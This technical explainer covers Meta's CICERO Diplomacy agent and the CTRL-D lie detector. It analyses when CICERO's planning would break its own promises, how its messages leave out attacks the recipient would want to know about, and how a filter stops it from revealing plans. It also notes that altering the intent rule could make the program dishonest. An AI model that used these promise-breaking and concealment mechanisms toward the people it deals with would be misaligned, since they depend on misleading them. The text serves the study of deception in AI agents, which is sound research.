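The calculation simulates only one turn and relies on the value model for everything after it, so a lie that prepares an attack two years later counts only to the extent that the value model's estimate of the next position reflects the danger. The calculation also uses the same mixture of six λ values for every opponent. Any difference between a neighbour who has kept several promises when breaking them would have helped him and one who has broken them all must therefore come from the anchor, which takes in the conversation and recent orders. As a result, an honest player with a tempting opportunity will look less reliable than he is.

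In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues built an explicit detector on top of CICERO's value model. Their system, CTRL-D (short for Counterfactual RL against Deception, where RL is reinforcement learning), first converts a message into a formal proposal containing an action â_i that the recipient *i* should play and an action â_j that the sender *j* promises in return. It then compares the proposal with the recipient's own plan a_i and with another action a_j that the sender might play instead. Three differences in expected score serve as warning signs:

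- Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)
- Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)
- Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

England's offer to leave the Channel if France withdraws its fleet can illustrate the bait, the switch and the edge, again with invented numbers. France expects a score of 0.22 if both sides do as proposed, 0.20 if England leaves but France stays, and 0.15 if France withdraws and England attacks. The bait is the 0.02 France seems to gain by accepting. The switch is the 0.07 France loses if it accepts and England breaks its word. An attack brings England 0.19 if the French fleet has gone and 0.16 if it has stayed, so the edge is 0.03.

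The edge measures something slightly different from piKL. piKL estimates England's motive for breaking the promise by comparing what England gets from attacking with what it gets from retreating. The edge is how much an English attack would gain from French cooperation, which is a motive for making the promise. CTRL-D passes the three values and a numerical representation of the message text to a small neural network, which classifies the message as deceptive or not.

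Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from the games in which Peskov and colleagues had asked senders to mark their own lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, for a precision of 95%, though a figure based on so few messages is uncertain. It missed the other 61 lies, so its recall, the share of lies it found, was 23.8%. On the much larger webDiplomacy collection, where nobody had marked the lies, reviewers compared the promises in flagged messages with the orders the senders submitted and found a precision of 72.7%. The study has no recall figure for that collection because the reviewers checked only messages that a detector had flagged.

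For comparison, the team gave a general language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the message, the board and the orders that CICERO's policy predicted for the sender without reading any dialogue. When asked directly whether the sender was being deceptive, the model flagged 45.5% of the messages. It found 55% of the lies, but only 9.5% of its flags were correct, hardly better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random. It tended to treat any difference between the predicted and proposed orders as a sign of deception, although a player usually has many reasonable options. The model was small even then, so the result is little evidence of what larger or newer models could do with the same information.

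CTRL-D flagged only one honest message, in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet defending Sweden. Germany kept its promise even though it could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia. piKL would probably have rated this promise as less credible too, because it also treats an opportunity to profit as a reason for doubt. Neither method can identify a player who resists temptation unless the conversation or recent orders contain some sign of it.

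Most of the misses had a different cause. Of the 61 missed lies, 41 contained no proposal that the system could turn into orders. When people corrected the formal proposals for the other 20 by hand, recall rose only to 30%. Many lies in Diplomacy don't mention orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies in Peskov's games by keyword, and only 286 contained words such as "support", "move" or "attack". The others included false excuses, declarations of friendship and claims not to have decided yet.

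CICERO's anchor has an advantage here because it takes the text of the messages as input and does not need to extract a proposal first. If people who write "I'm not sure yet" in a certain kind of position often attack, it can learn to predict the attack. It is hard to say whether it did so reliably, because the truce and the false thanks are single positions that the team chose as illustrations. Wongkamjan and colleagues designed CTRL-D to warn human players about suspicious offers, and did not test whether adding its warnings to CICERO's planning would improve the predictions.

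## Choosing CICERO's own orders: how much a promise weighs

In one version of the truce example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England promises to leave the English Channel if France moves its army in Kiel to Munich and its army in Holland to Belgium. CICERO, playing France, pulls its fleet back to the North Atlantic, which fits the truce it had suggested, but keeps both armies where they are. The team explains that CICERO rejected moving them during planning because this would have made it too vulnerable.

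CICERO compares complete actions rather than accepting or refusing an offer as a whole. The candidates here include full compliance, withdrawing the fleet while the armies stay, and attacking Edinburgh. England's promise was conditional, but both players submit their orders at the same time, so England can't check on the armies before it moves its own fleet. CICERO therefore uses the same forecast for England whichever French action it is considering. Once negotiation ends, refusing part of the deal can't reduce England's cooperation that turn, although England will see afterwards what France did.

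### Joining six forecasts into one

The pairwise planning runs give CICERO six separate forecasts. It has to combine them before it can compare its own actions, because players who have talked in private tend to coordinate their moves.

In the team's example, Germany has secretly agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. If CICERO were playing Austria and had an army in Munich, it might separately forecast, to use invented numbers, a 70% chance that France moves to Ruhr and a 30% chance that it moves to Munich, and a 60% chance that Germany supports a move to Ruhr and a 40% chance that it supports a move to Munich. If CICERO simply multiplied these probabilities, it would expect Germany to support a move that France doesn't make 46% of the time.

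CICERO instead draws 1,000 combinations from the separate forecasts and gives each combination *a* a weight:

w(a) = π_RL(a) / ∏_j π_RL(a_j).

Here π_RL is the self-play policy. The numerator is the probability it gives to the whole combination, and the denominator is the product of the probabilities it gives to each player's part separately. Suppose the policy gives 45% to each of the two matching combinations and 5% to each mismatch. Each player's two options then have a probability of 50% each, so a matching combination has a weight of 0.45/0.25, or 1.8, and a mismatch has 0.05/0.25, or 0.2.

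| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Expected number of samples | Weight | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 420 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 280 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 180 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Munich | Munich | 120 | 1.8 | 20% |

The chance of a supported attack on Munich has risen from 12% to 20%, which gives Austria more reason to defend it. Ruhr is still the more likely target, as it was in the separate forecasts. The division preserves that order because it cancels the self-play policy's own prediction of where France will go and leaves only its tendency to match moves with supports. If the self-play policy predicted the two players' orders independently, every weight would be 1 and the probabilities would not change.

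The method can only reweight combinations that CICERO has sampled. Six players with 35 actions each have about 1.8 billion combinations, so 1,000 samples will miss many unlikely but dangerous ones. The self-play policy also adds information only about how allies generally behave, not about the terms of a particular secret deal.

### Scoring CICERO's own actions

With the joint forecast π_−i in hand, CICERO chooses the action *a* that maximises

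u(a, π_−i) + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here u is CICERO's expected score if it plays *a*, averaged over what the other players may do, and τ(a) is the probability of *a* under CICERO's own anchor policy. The trade-off is the same as in piKL, but for a player who chooses a single action. A policy that always plays *a* has a KL divergence of ln[1/τ(a)] from the anchor, so subtracting λ times that divergence is the same as adding λ ln τ(a).

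The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the anchor term works as a deduction. The deduction is zero for an action with a probability of 100% under the anchor, 0.0021 for one with a probability of 50%, and 0.0138 for one with a probability of 1%. The following invented numbers show how the formula could produce France's split decision.

| French action | Anchor probability | Expected score | Deduction | Total |
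|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the fleet and vacate Kiel and Holland | 60% | 0.170 | 0.0015 | 0.1685 |
| Withdraw the fleet and keep the armies in place | 25% | 0.190 | 0.0042 | 0.1858 |
| Attack Edinburgh and keep the armies in place | 5% | 0.193 | 0.0090 | 0.1840 |

People would most often comply fully after this conversation, but full compliance loses 0.020 in expected score, far more than the anchor can make up. The attack on Edinburgh has the best expected score by a small margin, but people seldom attack in the middle of truce talks, so its larger deduction puts it behind the withdrawal. CICERO therefore keeps its armies in place because of expected score, and holds back its fleet because of the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues don't publish the scores for their example, so the withdrawal may have won on expected score alone in the real calculation.

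### What nine to one is worth

The formula implies a limit on how much a promise can weigh. Let *p* be the action CICERO has promised and *r* a rival action that breaks the promise. CICERO prefers *p* as long as

u(r) − u(p) < λ ln[τ(p) / τ(r)].

If the dialogue makes the promised action nine times as likely as the rival action in the anchor, the right-hand side is 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.0066. CICERO will then break its promise only if doing so would gain it more than 0.0066 of the total score. That threshold is less than a twentieth of an average player's share, which is 0.143. These figures and those in the next table are calculated from the published formula and are not results that the team reported.

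| How many times as likely the anchor makes the promised action | Largest gain the promise can outweigh | As a percentage of an average share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0021 | 1.5% |
| 9 | 0.0066 | 4.6% |
| 99 | 0.0138 | 9.6% |
| 999 | 0.0207 | 14.5% |

Because of the logarithm, going from 9 to 999 only roughly triples the weight of the promise.

A supply centre can be worth much more than this. Suppose the players hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres on the last turn of a game, and CICERO, with five, can take one from the player with six. Its share would rise from 25/238 to 36/238, a gain of 0.046. For a promise to prevent the capture, the anchor would have to make the promised action about five million times as likely as the capture. Earlier in the game a centre may change hands again, so the expected gains are often smaller and a promise is more likely to decide CICERO's move.

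The main text of the *Science* paper describes the chosen action as "as consistent as possible" with the dialogue, which is stronger than the formula supports. According to the more exact supplement, λ is small, and CICERO preferred consistency with the dialogue when several actions had similar predicted values. A promise is in effect a tie-breaker, with somewhat more weight when the anchor policy gives the promised action a very high probability.

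The anchor also determines which 35 actions are on the shortlist before CICERO compares any scores. CICERO samples one more action from the imitation intent model, which predicts what people would talk about next, and adds it to the candidates for itself and for the recipient so that planning considers an action that suits the conversation.

### Why CICERO is freer than the players it predicts

When CICERO predicts other players, it draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. To choose its own orders, it uses a λ of 0.003, close to the second lowest of those values. If it used 0.3 instead, a nine-to-one promise would outweigh gains of up to 0.66.

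The invented England from the earlier example has promised to retreat, its anchor favours retreating by nine to one, and it would gain 0.02 by attacking. CICERO forecast a 53% chance that this player would retreat. In the same position CICERO itself would attack every time, because 0.02 is about three times the gain that the promise can outweigh. When the gain is small, CICERO is more likely to keep its promise than it expects another player to be. If attacking gained only 0.005, CICERO would always retreat, but it would forecast only about a 70% chance that another player would.

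Bakhtin and colleagues introduced this difference because they wanted the dialogue to strongly influence what CICERO expects from others, while leaving CICERO room to depart from the action a human would most likely choose in its place when that action was poor. A good forecast has to include the mistakes people make, but a program that kept its own choices as close to the anchor would repeat those mistakes.

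CICERO's no-press forerunner, Diplodocus, had the same arrangement. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a good policy for playing with people differs from a model of them and should be closer to a best response to that model. Diplodocus drew λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1 for its forecasts and used 0.0001 for its own moves after the first turn. CICERO's 0.003 is thirty times as high. With Diplodocus's setting, an action nine times as likely in the anchor would have an advantage of only 0.0002 in score, so CICERO gives human habit, and with it the conversation, much more weight than Diplodocus did. The ratio is only a rough guide, though, because the scores in the two papers come from different networks and different versions of the game.

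If the tenfold increase in λ on the first turn also applies to the value of 0.003, a nine-to-one promise could outweigh a gain of 0.066 on that turn.

### How a promise enters the calculation

CICERO's promises affect its orders through the message history, as it keeps no separate list of them. The anchor model uses this history to predict everyone's orders, including CICERO's own. When CICERO tells England that it will move its fleet back to the North Atlantic, the probability of that withdrawal goes up the next time CICERO plans, because people who write such messages usually do withdraw.

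The promise itself contributes only what the message adds. Suppose the board already made withdrawing three times as likely as attacking, and the message raises this to nine times. Half of the 0.0066 was there before CICERO wrote anything, and the promise added the other half, which is 0.003 × ln 3, or 0.0033. A promise that people often break in such positions would add less.

The message also changes CICERO's forecast of England's orders. According to Meta AI, CICERO predicts what the other players think its own policy will be. In the planning run for England, a French promise to withdraw makes a French withdrawal more likely, and England's predicted orders adjust to that. A promise of support helps both sides, because England is more likely to order a move it expects France to support, which makes giving the support more valuable to France.

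A promise not to attack can make attacking more tempting if the other player believes it. Suppose that attacking Edinburgh brings France 0.02 more than withdrawing if England trusts the truce and lowers its guard, and 0.02 less if England stays on guard. If England is equally likely to do either, attacking has no advantage and France withdraws. With an anchor of nine to one favoring withdrawal, France keeps its promise until England's chance of lowering its guard reaches about 66%, above which the expected gain from attacking exceeds 0.0066. In the published example, CICERO predicted with 85% probability that England would retreat and still withdrew its own fleet, so an attack there can't have offered much more than the truce did.

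Messages from other players enter the anchor in the same way, which is a reason to keep λ small. Russia's false thanks to England led the imitation policy to give 85% to a convoy to Belgium. Suppose that 85% all went to one action, and the remaining 15% to one action with a convoy to Norway. With λ at 0.003, the false message could then outweigh a loss of 0.003 × ln(85/15), or 0.0052. With λ at 0.3, it could outweigh a loss of 0.52, more than half the points in the game. The formula has no separate term for promises that CICERO really made, so a higher λ would make CICERO more likely to keep its promises but also easier to trick into keeping agreements that never existed. The low value limits the damage from such lies but doesn't rule it out, so the team's claim that planning eliminates the weakness is slightly too strong.

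### Learning what a position is worth without talk

Everything in the comparison except the anchor term depends on the value model. The human games alone were not enough to train a good one, because the webDiplomacy data contain only about 100,000 final results, and the result of a game is very noisy evidence about a position halfway through it. So the team used self-play, which can produce as many games as computing time allows.

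The self-play contained no conversation, but the private deals behind the human games still show up in the data as coordinated moves. To preserve this coordination, the team trained an imitation policy that predicts all seven players' orders jointly, and used it as the anchor for self-play. If *a* is now a combination of actions for all seven players, the target is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Σ_i Q_i(a_i) / λ),

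where τ(a) is the joint imitation policy's probability for the whole combination and Q_i(a_i) is the expected score of player *i*'s action. With a separate anchor for each player, a German support for Munich would be just as compatible with a French move to Ruhr as with one to Munich. The joint anchor makes the mismatch unlikely from the start, and expected score then shifts probability towards the better plans.

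If each player has 35 actions, there are more than ten billion combinations, too many to list. The team therefore approximated the target with 100 samples per position and a fixed λ of 0.03. Training went round the following loop:

1. From the current board, the program estimates the expected score of each player's candidate actions, using the current policy and value networks.
2. It samples combinations from the improved joint policy, simulates the turn, and computes the average value of the resulting boards.
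3. It trains the policy network towards the improved policy and the value network towards that average.
4. It plays one of the sampled combinations and repeats the process from the new board.

The human anchor stays fixed throughout, so that the players in these simulated games don't drift into conventions of their own.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether CICERO's value model captured coordination by playing an agent with different value models against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves. The agent scored 55% with CICERO's value model, 47% with one from the Diplodocus training method, which treats players as independent, and 45% and 46% with two based on imitation. Against programs that chose their moves independently, the two self-play models switched places, with CICERO's scoring 22% and the Diplodocus one 26%. This reversal is good evidence for the team's explanation,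 because a model that assumes neighbours act together should misjudge positions where they don't.

The value model also affected the complete agent's scores. Against six imitation agents, CICERO scored 32.0% with its usual value model and 25.8% with one trained only on human games. Against six ordinary copies of CICERO, the version with the model trained only on human games scored 8.2%, below the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give.

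### The missing price of lost trust

Training teaches the value model how allies tend to coordinate, but not whether a particular ally still trusts CICERO. Suppose France promises England that it will withdraw, then attacks Edinburgh. The value model can't account for the broken promise, but it can account for the attack, since the attack appears in the recent orders and countries that have just been attacked may be more likely to fight back in the human games.

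A careful human player would include the loss of trust. Suppose the attack gains France 0.02, but England's anger at being deceived loses France 0.03 over the following years, beyond the harm that would follow any attack. The player should keep the promise. CICERO compares the 0.02 with the 0.0066 from a nine-to-one anchor and attacks, for a net loss of 0.01. When England complains on the next turn, the complaint enters the dialogue history and CICERO may correctly predict a more hostile England, but the attack has already happened.

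The formula has no penalty for breaking a promise, and the anchor term is a poor substitute for one. Losing an ally does the most harm in the early years, when the allies could still work together for many turns, and none after the final turn. But for a given ratio of probabilities, the formula gives a promise the same weight in 1902 as in 1908. The anchor model receives the date, so it may have learned that people break more promises near the end, which would lower the ratio. That adjustment would reflect how people behave, not an estimate of what CICERO stands to lose.

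Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that CICERO "reasoned about dialogue purely in terms of players' actions for the current turn", and they suggest that modelling dialogue's long-term effect on relationships might let it use dialogue more strategically. Meta AI's announcement makes a stronger claim, that CICERO can deduce that it will need a certain player's support later in the game and then work out how to win that player's favour. The value model can score positions higher when a neighbour is likely to be useful, and the message model can write friendly messages because it imitates people who do. But the planning method in the *Science* paper does not estimate how much favour a message or a kept promise would earn. When CICERO gives up a centre to spare an ally, it does so because the board, the forecasts and the small anchor term support that move on that turn.

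## Writing messages from a plan: England's three plans

The orders that CICERO chooses for itself become half of an intent, the list of planned orders that steers its messages. To show the effect of changing this list, Bakhtin and colleagues had CICERO, playing England, generate messages to France, Germany and Russia under three different English plans. The position seems to be from the fall of the first year. England's army is in Edinburgh, and its two fleets must be in the North Sea and the Norwegian Sea for the plans below to be possible.

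| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium plan: carry the army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support from Edinburgh to Belgium | Asks for support for the convoy to Belgium and argues that France will fall | Asks how Germany will open, mentions a chance at Belgium and a need for Russian help into Denmark next year |
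| Barents plan: carry the army to Norway and send a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan for Belgium is | Announces the convoy to Norway and the move to the Barents Sea | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
| French plan: carry the army to Norway and support France into Belgium, which keeps Germany out | Offers support into Belgium and otherwise expects to "poke" Holland | Predicts three new German units unless France gets in the way, and asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |

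### Which words come from which orders

An intent contains only the sender's and recipient's orders. Each plan therefore needs three intents, which combine the same English orders with those of France, Germany or Russia.

In the Belgium plan, the French orders include support for the English army. CICERO asks France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?", which is little more than the order phrased as a question, and asks Germany for the same support. Russia has no part in the attack on Belgium, so CICERO asks it for nothing this turn. The remark about Denmark next year may come from the orders for later turns, because an intent in the fall runs until the following spring. The question about how Germany will "open" doesn't fit the position, because England's army could only be in Edinburgh after the opening moves.

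In the Barents plan, England needs nothing from France, and the message to France, "What's the plan for Bel?", would suit almost any set of English orders. The message to Germany is much more specific and includes both English moves, "I will be convoying my army to Norway and moving to Barrents Sea." The misspelling is the model's.

In the French plan, the Norwegian Sea fleet can carry the army to Norway, which leaves the North Sea fleet free to support France into Belgium. CICERO offers France that support, with a move against Holland as an alternative. The message model added the alternative, which can't have come from the intent because the only fleet within reach of Holland already has an order to support France.

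CICERO sends Russia the same message in the Barents plan as in the French plan. England is putting an army in Norway in both, so the question fits both sets of orders. In the Barents plan, however, CICERO doesn't mention the fleet that is about to arrive next to St Petersburg. Similarly, in the French plan, CICERO tells Germany to expect three new units unless France interferes, but doesn't mention that England is about to help France interfere. Neither message misstates England's orders, but each omits the order its recipient would most want to know about.

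The team selected these nine messages as illustrations. They show that changing the intent can turn a request into an offer, but not how reliably this happens. The same intent can also produce different messages, because the message model draws each token at random from the most likely candidates, which together make up 90% of the probability.

### Assembling an intent during a game

In a game, CICERO's half of the intent for the current turn is the single action it plans to play at that point. The recipient's half is harder to choose. If CICERO used the recipient's most likely action, its messages would mostly describe what that player was going to do anyway, but if it used the action that would help CICERO most, it might ask France to leave its home centres undefended.

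The program therefore limits the choice to actions that pass two tests. Let π_j(a) be the probability that piKL gives to action *a* of recipient *j*, and let q_j(a) be its probability under the imitation intent model, which predicts what a person would write about next. An action qualifies if

π_j(a) ≥ 0.1 × max π_j and q_j(a) ≥ 0.1 × max q_j.

Here max π_j and max q_j are the probabilities of the most likely action under each model. Among the actions that qualify, CICERO chooses the one that gives it the highest expected score, assuming it plays its own intended action.

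Suppose CICERO plans the convoy to Belgium and is about to write to France. The numbers below are invented.

| French action | Probability under piKL | Probability under the imitation intent model | England's expected score | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Belgium itself | 45% | 40% | 0.16 | Yes |
| Stay away from Belgium | 30% | 30% | 0.18 | Yes |
| Support England into Belgium | 12% | 25% | 0.21 | Yes |
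| Attack Germany in Munich | 10% | 2% | 0.22 | No |
| Leave Brest undefended | 1% | 1% | 0.24 | No |

To go into the intent, an action needs a probability of at least 4.5% under piKL and 4% under the imitation intent model. Leaving Brest undefended falls below both thresholds. The attack on Munich is a plausible enough French move to meet the first, but it falls below the second because people in this position would seldom write to France about it. Of the remaining actions, French support scores highest for England, so it goes into the intent.

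CICERO now asks France for support, although it predicts only a 12% chance that France will give it. The recipient's half of an intent is therefore a proposal and can differ widely from what CICERO predicts the recipient will do. Sending the request can change that prediction the next time CICERO plans.

An action can pass the piKL test because people usually take it after such a conversation, or because it would benefit the recipient, even if people often overlook it. piKL mixes six equally likely types of player, from imitative to value-seeking, so an action that only the most value-seeking type would choose can still get about a sixth of the probability. That is enough to pass, since the threshold is never above 10%. CICERO can therefore suggest a better move than the one the recipient was likely to find, as long as the move also passes the conversation test.

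Meta's project page for CICERO gives examples of such proposals. CICERO, playing Austria, suggests that Italy move from Venice to Piedmont. Meta says this helps hold off France and makes Austria safer, because an army in Venice can move directly into the Austrian centre of Trieste. Italy then offers to support Austria into the Aegean Sea. CICERO instead proposes that Italy go to the Eastern Mediterranean while Austria moves towards the Aegean, and Italy agrees. According to Meta, this committed Italy more deeply to the alliance and left Austrian territory less exposed. The page gives no expected scores for these moves, but both proposals are consistent with a rule that picks the best option for CICERO among those an ally might accept.

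The team tends to describe the proposals as good for both sides. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, it wrote that CICERO's planning engine finds "mutually beneficial moves to suggest to other players". But the recipient's interest counts only in the piKL test, which an action can pass just because human players often choose it. Among the actions that pass, CICERO picks the one that scores best for itself, even if another would be much better for the recipient.

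### When no action qualifies

Sometimes no action passes both tests. Suppose England and France are at war, and piKL gives a 90% probability to a French attack and 6% to a retreat. People in this position mostly write about ending the war, so the imitation intent model gives 90% to the retreat and 4% to the attack. Each test requires at least 9%, so the retreat fails under piKL and the attack fails under the imitation intent model.

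CICERO then uses the most likely action under the imitation intent model, which is the retreat here. This gives the message model a subject that people write about in such positions. However, CICERO may propose something that is unlikely according to its own planning, and it doesn't compare expected scores when choosing the proposal. The fallback applies only to the recipient's half, and CICERO's own half remains the action it plans to play.

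### Orders for later turns

An intent also includes orders for both players up to the next turn in which units move. In a fall turn, these cover any retreats, the new units built in winter and the moves of the following spring. The imitation intent model supplies these later orders. It generates an intent as text, one piece at a time, so the program can start the text with the planned orders for the current turn and have the model continue it with the orders it predicts are most likely.

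If CICERO plans the convoy to Belgium, the model therefore predicts what people in England's position would propose for the spring after such a convoy. Bakhtin and colleagues did not use planning for these spring orders because the future position is so uncertain that choosing the best orders matters less, and because skipping it saved time.

As a result, CICERO's statements about next spring have a much weaker basis than its statements about the current turn, though a player who receives both can't tell the difference. When CICERO tells France that it will support the convoy, that order is its current choice. When it tells Russia about Denmark next year, any orders the message is based on are a guess at what a human might plan, and CICERO has not compared them with alternatives. It will choose its spring orders from scratch when spring comes.

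### Honesty about the current plan

Bakhtin and colleagues state that basing the intent on the action CICERO itself plans to take maximises its honesty and ability to coordinate. If France agrees to support the convoy to Belgium, the support is useful only if the English army goes there. MetaAI_Official adds that CICERO may later change its mind about what it discussed, but that it does not lie to mislead opponents.

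This honesty depends on how the designers chose the intents, because the message model would also accept an intent that differed from CICERO's plan. If CICERO planned to attack France but gave the model an intent in which England supported France, the model would probably write a friendly offer of support. The designers could therefore make the program dishonest without a new message model, by changing the rule that fills in its own half of the intent.

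The rule also can't prevent omissions like the one in the message to Russia. An intent lists the moves to Norway and the Barents Sea but doesn't indicate whether a message should mention both, one or neither.

### Plans that people keep quiet about

Attacks are difficult for this method. If CICERO plans to take Holland from Germany, its half of the intent for a message to Germany contains the attack. But players rarely announce such attacks to the victim. They write about something else or promise peace, and the annotation model labels messages according to their words, so the label usually omits the attack. The message model was therefore trained on few messages labeled with an attack on the recipient, and many of those are probably threats or parts of open quarrels.

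Bakhtin and colleagues describe two resulting problems. The model may follow the intent and write a message that reveals the attack to Germany, which gives Germany a chance to defend Holland. Or the intent may be so unlike the training examples (*out of distribution*) that the model writes a poor message. The recipient's half of the intent has some protection against this because it normally has to pass the test under the imitation intent model. CICERO chooses its own half without such a test, mainly for its expected score, even if people would rarely write about those moves.

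When CICERO wrote to a player it planned to attack, the designers kept the true plan in the intent and relied on message filters to catch harmful messages. They could have replaced the attack with a friendlier action, which would have given the message model a familiar input, but the model would then have written about a plan that CICERO did not have.

### Rating the messages in 126 situations

To measure what intents contributed, the team compared three versions of the message model. The first, a plain language model, received only the dialogue. The second also received the game state, and the full model received intents as well. Two expert Diplomacy players judged whether each message fit the game state, whether it fit the agent's plan, and whether it was notably better than what an average human would write.

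| Message model | Consistent with the plan | Consistent with the game state | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 76.19% | 61.90% | 20.64% | 8.02 |
| With game state | 83.33% | 84.13% | 29.37% | 7.94 |
| With game state and intents | 92.86% | 87.30% | 37.30% | 7.70 |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of messages out of 126. Adding intents reduced messages inconsistent with the plan from 21 to 9. It had much less effect on consistency with the game state. Adding the game state had already cut those errors from 48 to 20, and adding intents cut them to 16. Some reduction is plausible because every order in an intent is legal, which gives the model less opportunity to discuss impossible moves.

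A message can be consistent with a plan without expressing it, so the plain language model could score 76% without receiving a plan. "What's the plan for Bel?", for example, contradicts none of the three English plans, and a model that wrote only such questions would do very well on this measure. The share of inconsistent messages, which fell from 24% to 17% and then to 7%, is therefore more informative.

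With only 126 situations, some of the differences could be due to chance. Adding intents raised plan consistency by about 9.5 percentage points and the share of high-quality messages by about 8 points. Treating the ratings as independent samples gives standard errors of about 4 and 6 points, respectively, so these ratings alone are weak evidence that intents improved overall quality. The difference in quality between the plain language model and the full model is nearly 17 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

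Both raters were among the paper's authors. They knew that models had written all the messages but not which model had written which, so they could not simply favour their own system. They had also picked situations they found interesting from a test set of human games. The percentages may differ from what the models would achieve over whole games, where many messages are routine.

The raters saw the messages before any filtering, so the table measures the message model's output, not what CICERO's opponents read. CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, about 132 per game. If 7% of them had been inconsistent with its plan, it would have sent about nine such messages per game, enough to damage several alliances.

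The team did not test a version without intents against people. MetaAI_Official explains that such a program would probably frustrate players, making them unlikely to cooperate with it, and that they would quickly recognise it as an AI. The same reply cites the ratings as evidence that a language model without intents writes messages inconsistent with the agent's plans and the game state. Some messages were inconsistent, though even the plain language model was consistent with the plan about three times in four. The ratings show that intents improved messages on average, but the effect of this improvement on human allies was not tested.

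### What an intent cannot express

An intent lists orders for two players, but much of what people write in Diplomacy is not about those orders. CICERO could still ask questions, give reasons and chat, because its message model had learned to do so from human games. But it could not use planning to decide when a question or a reason would be useful.

In the French plan, for instance, CICERO asks Germany whether it will block Russia. An intent has no place for questions, so the message model produced this one by imitation rather than by calculating how much the answer could help England. The model also produces explanations by imitation. In the Belgium plan, CICERO justifies its request to Germany by arguing that France will fall. This argument is not part of the English and German orders in the intent, and it fits poorly with the same plan's request for French help.

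Intents also leave out the actions of third parties. England might want to warn Russia that Germany is about to block Russia's move into Sweden, but the intent for a message to Russia contains only English and Russian orders. An intent cannot specify which part of a plan to share and which to conceal. Bakhtin and colleagues write that intents gave CICERO little control over uses of dialogue such as strategically revealing information, asking questions and explaining actions.

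The tone of a message depends on inputs other than the intent, including the conversation so far, so the model had little stylistic guidance at the start of a game. For CICERO's first message, the team inserted two messages written by Diplomacy experts into the history, as if CICERO had already sent them to other players. The model copied their friendly, detailed style, while the intent still controlled the substance. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, participants preferred the message written with these examples in 73% of cases.

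A scheduling model, which used the dialogue and the game state but not the intent, mostly determined whether CICERO wrote at all. It sometimes kept CICERO silent when its plan required coordination, so the team added a rule that CICERO would try to write to a player on any turn when its initial intent had one of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two game years, the rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns, but accounted for less than about 16% of the messages.

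Wongkamjan and colleagues describe CICERO's communication as "more transactional" than that of top human players, who rely on building alliances. Intents are probably part of the reason, since they let planning control which moves CICERO proposes but not how it builds a relationship.

The team kept intents simple because richer ones would have been harder to label, harder to plan with and less like the examples the message model was trained on. To use tone, for example, the planner would have needed an estimate of a friendly message's value, which the value model could not supply. An intent that includes an attack on the recipient is already unusual, and adding an instruction to write warmly would make it more so.

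## Filtering messages that contradict or reveal the plan

Suppose CICERO, playing England, plans to move its North Sea fleet into Holland, which belongs to Germany. The message model might depart from this intent and falsely promise Germany that the fleet will stay in the North Sea, or it might follow the intent and tell Germany about the attack.

In the recorded Stanford CS25 lecture *Strategic Games*, Noam Brown of the CICERO team describes a test in which an early version of CICERO revealed its plan. England told France that it had "hostile intentions" and that France must be wiped from the board, and asked France to provide a croissant. Bakhtin and colleagues call such disclosures information leaks and compare them to telling a rock-paper-scissors opponent that you are about to play rock.

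CICERO filters candidate messages after the message model writes them. One filter checks for messages that contradict the plan, another for messages that would reduce CICERO's score, and a group of classifiers for nonsense. A single bad message could lose an ally. It could also lead to more bad messages, because the message model tends to imitate the style of its own earlier messages.

### A promise that doesn't match the plan

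The *intent-correspondence filter* tests whether a message would make CICERO's planned action look less likely. It uses a model that predicts orders from dialogue and computes

Δ = P(a | D, m) − P(a | D),

where *a* is CICERO's planned action for the current turn, D is the dialogue so far and *m* is the candidate message. The filter rejects the message if Δ is below −0.005, which is a fall of more than half a percentage point.

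Suppose the model gives a probability of 10% to England's planned orders, including the attack on Holland. If England promised to keep its fleet in the North Sea, the probability might fall to 2%, so the filter would reject the promise. Announcing the attack might raise the probability to 70%, and that message would pass. A question about Russia would probably leave it near 10% and would pass too. The filter doesn't need to interpret a message, so it can reject a reassurance that names no unit, provided that people who write such reassurances seldom attack.

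To set the threshold, the team used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO had played against people. Annotators had marked 20 of these messages as contradicting the intents behind them. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) but also rejected about 238 of the other 993 (24%), so only about one in twenty rejected messages was a marked contradiction. Filtering reduced the share of marked contradictions from 2.0% of all the messages to 0.9% of those that passed.

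The 65% recall is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 contradictions. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 43% to 82%, and the team chose the threshold on the same messages, which tends to inflate the result. The team also reports a ROC AUC of 78%, based on the same 20 contradictions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen contradiction gets a lower Δ than a randomly chosen message that isn't one. Random guessing would score 50%.

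In the league games, the filter rejected 18.78% of the messages that CICERO generated. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how many of these contradicted the plan. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five self-play games found that most rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but that the bad ones were either poor dialogue or "generic waffle". The expert found no case of the filter blocking a contradiction that would have helped CICERO. The false alarms may therefore have done little harm, apart from the time spent writing replacements.

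### The Venice contradiction

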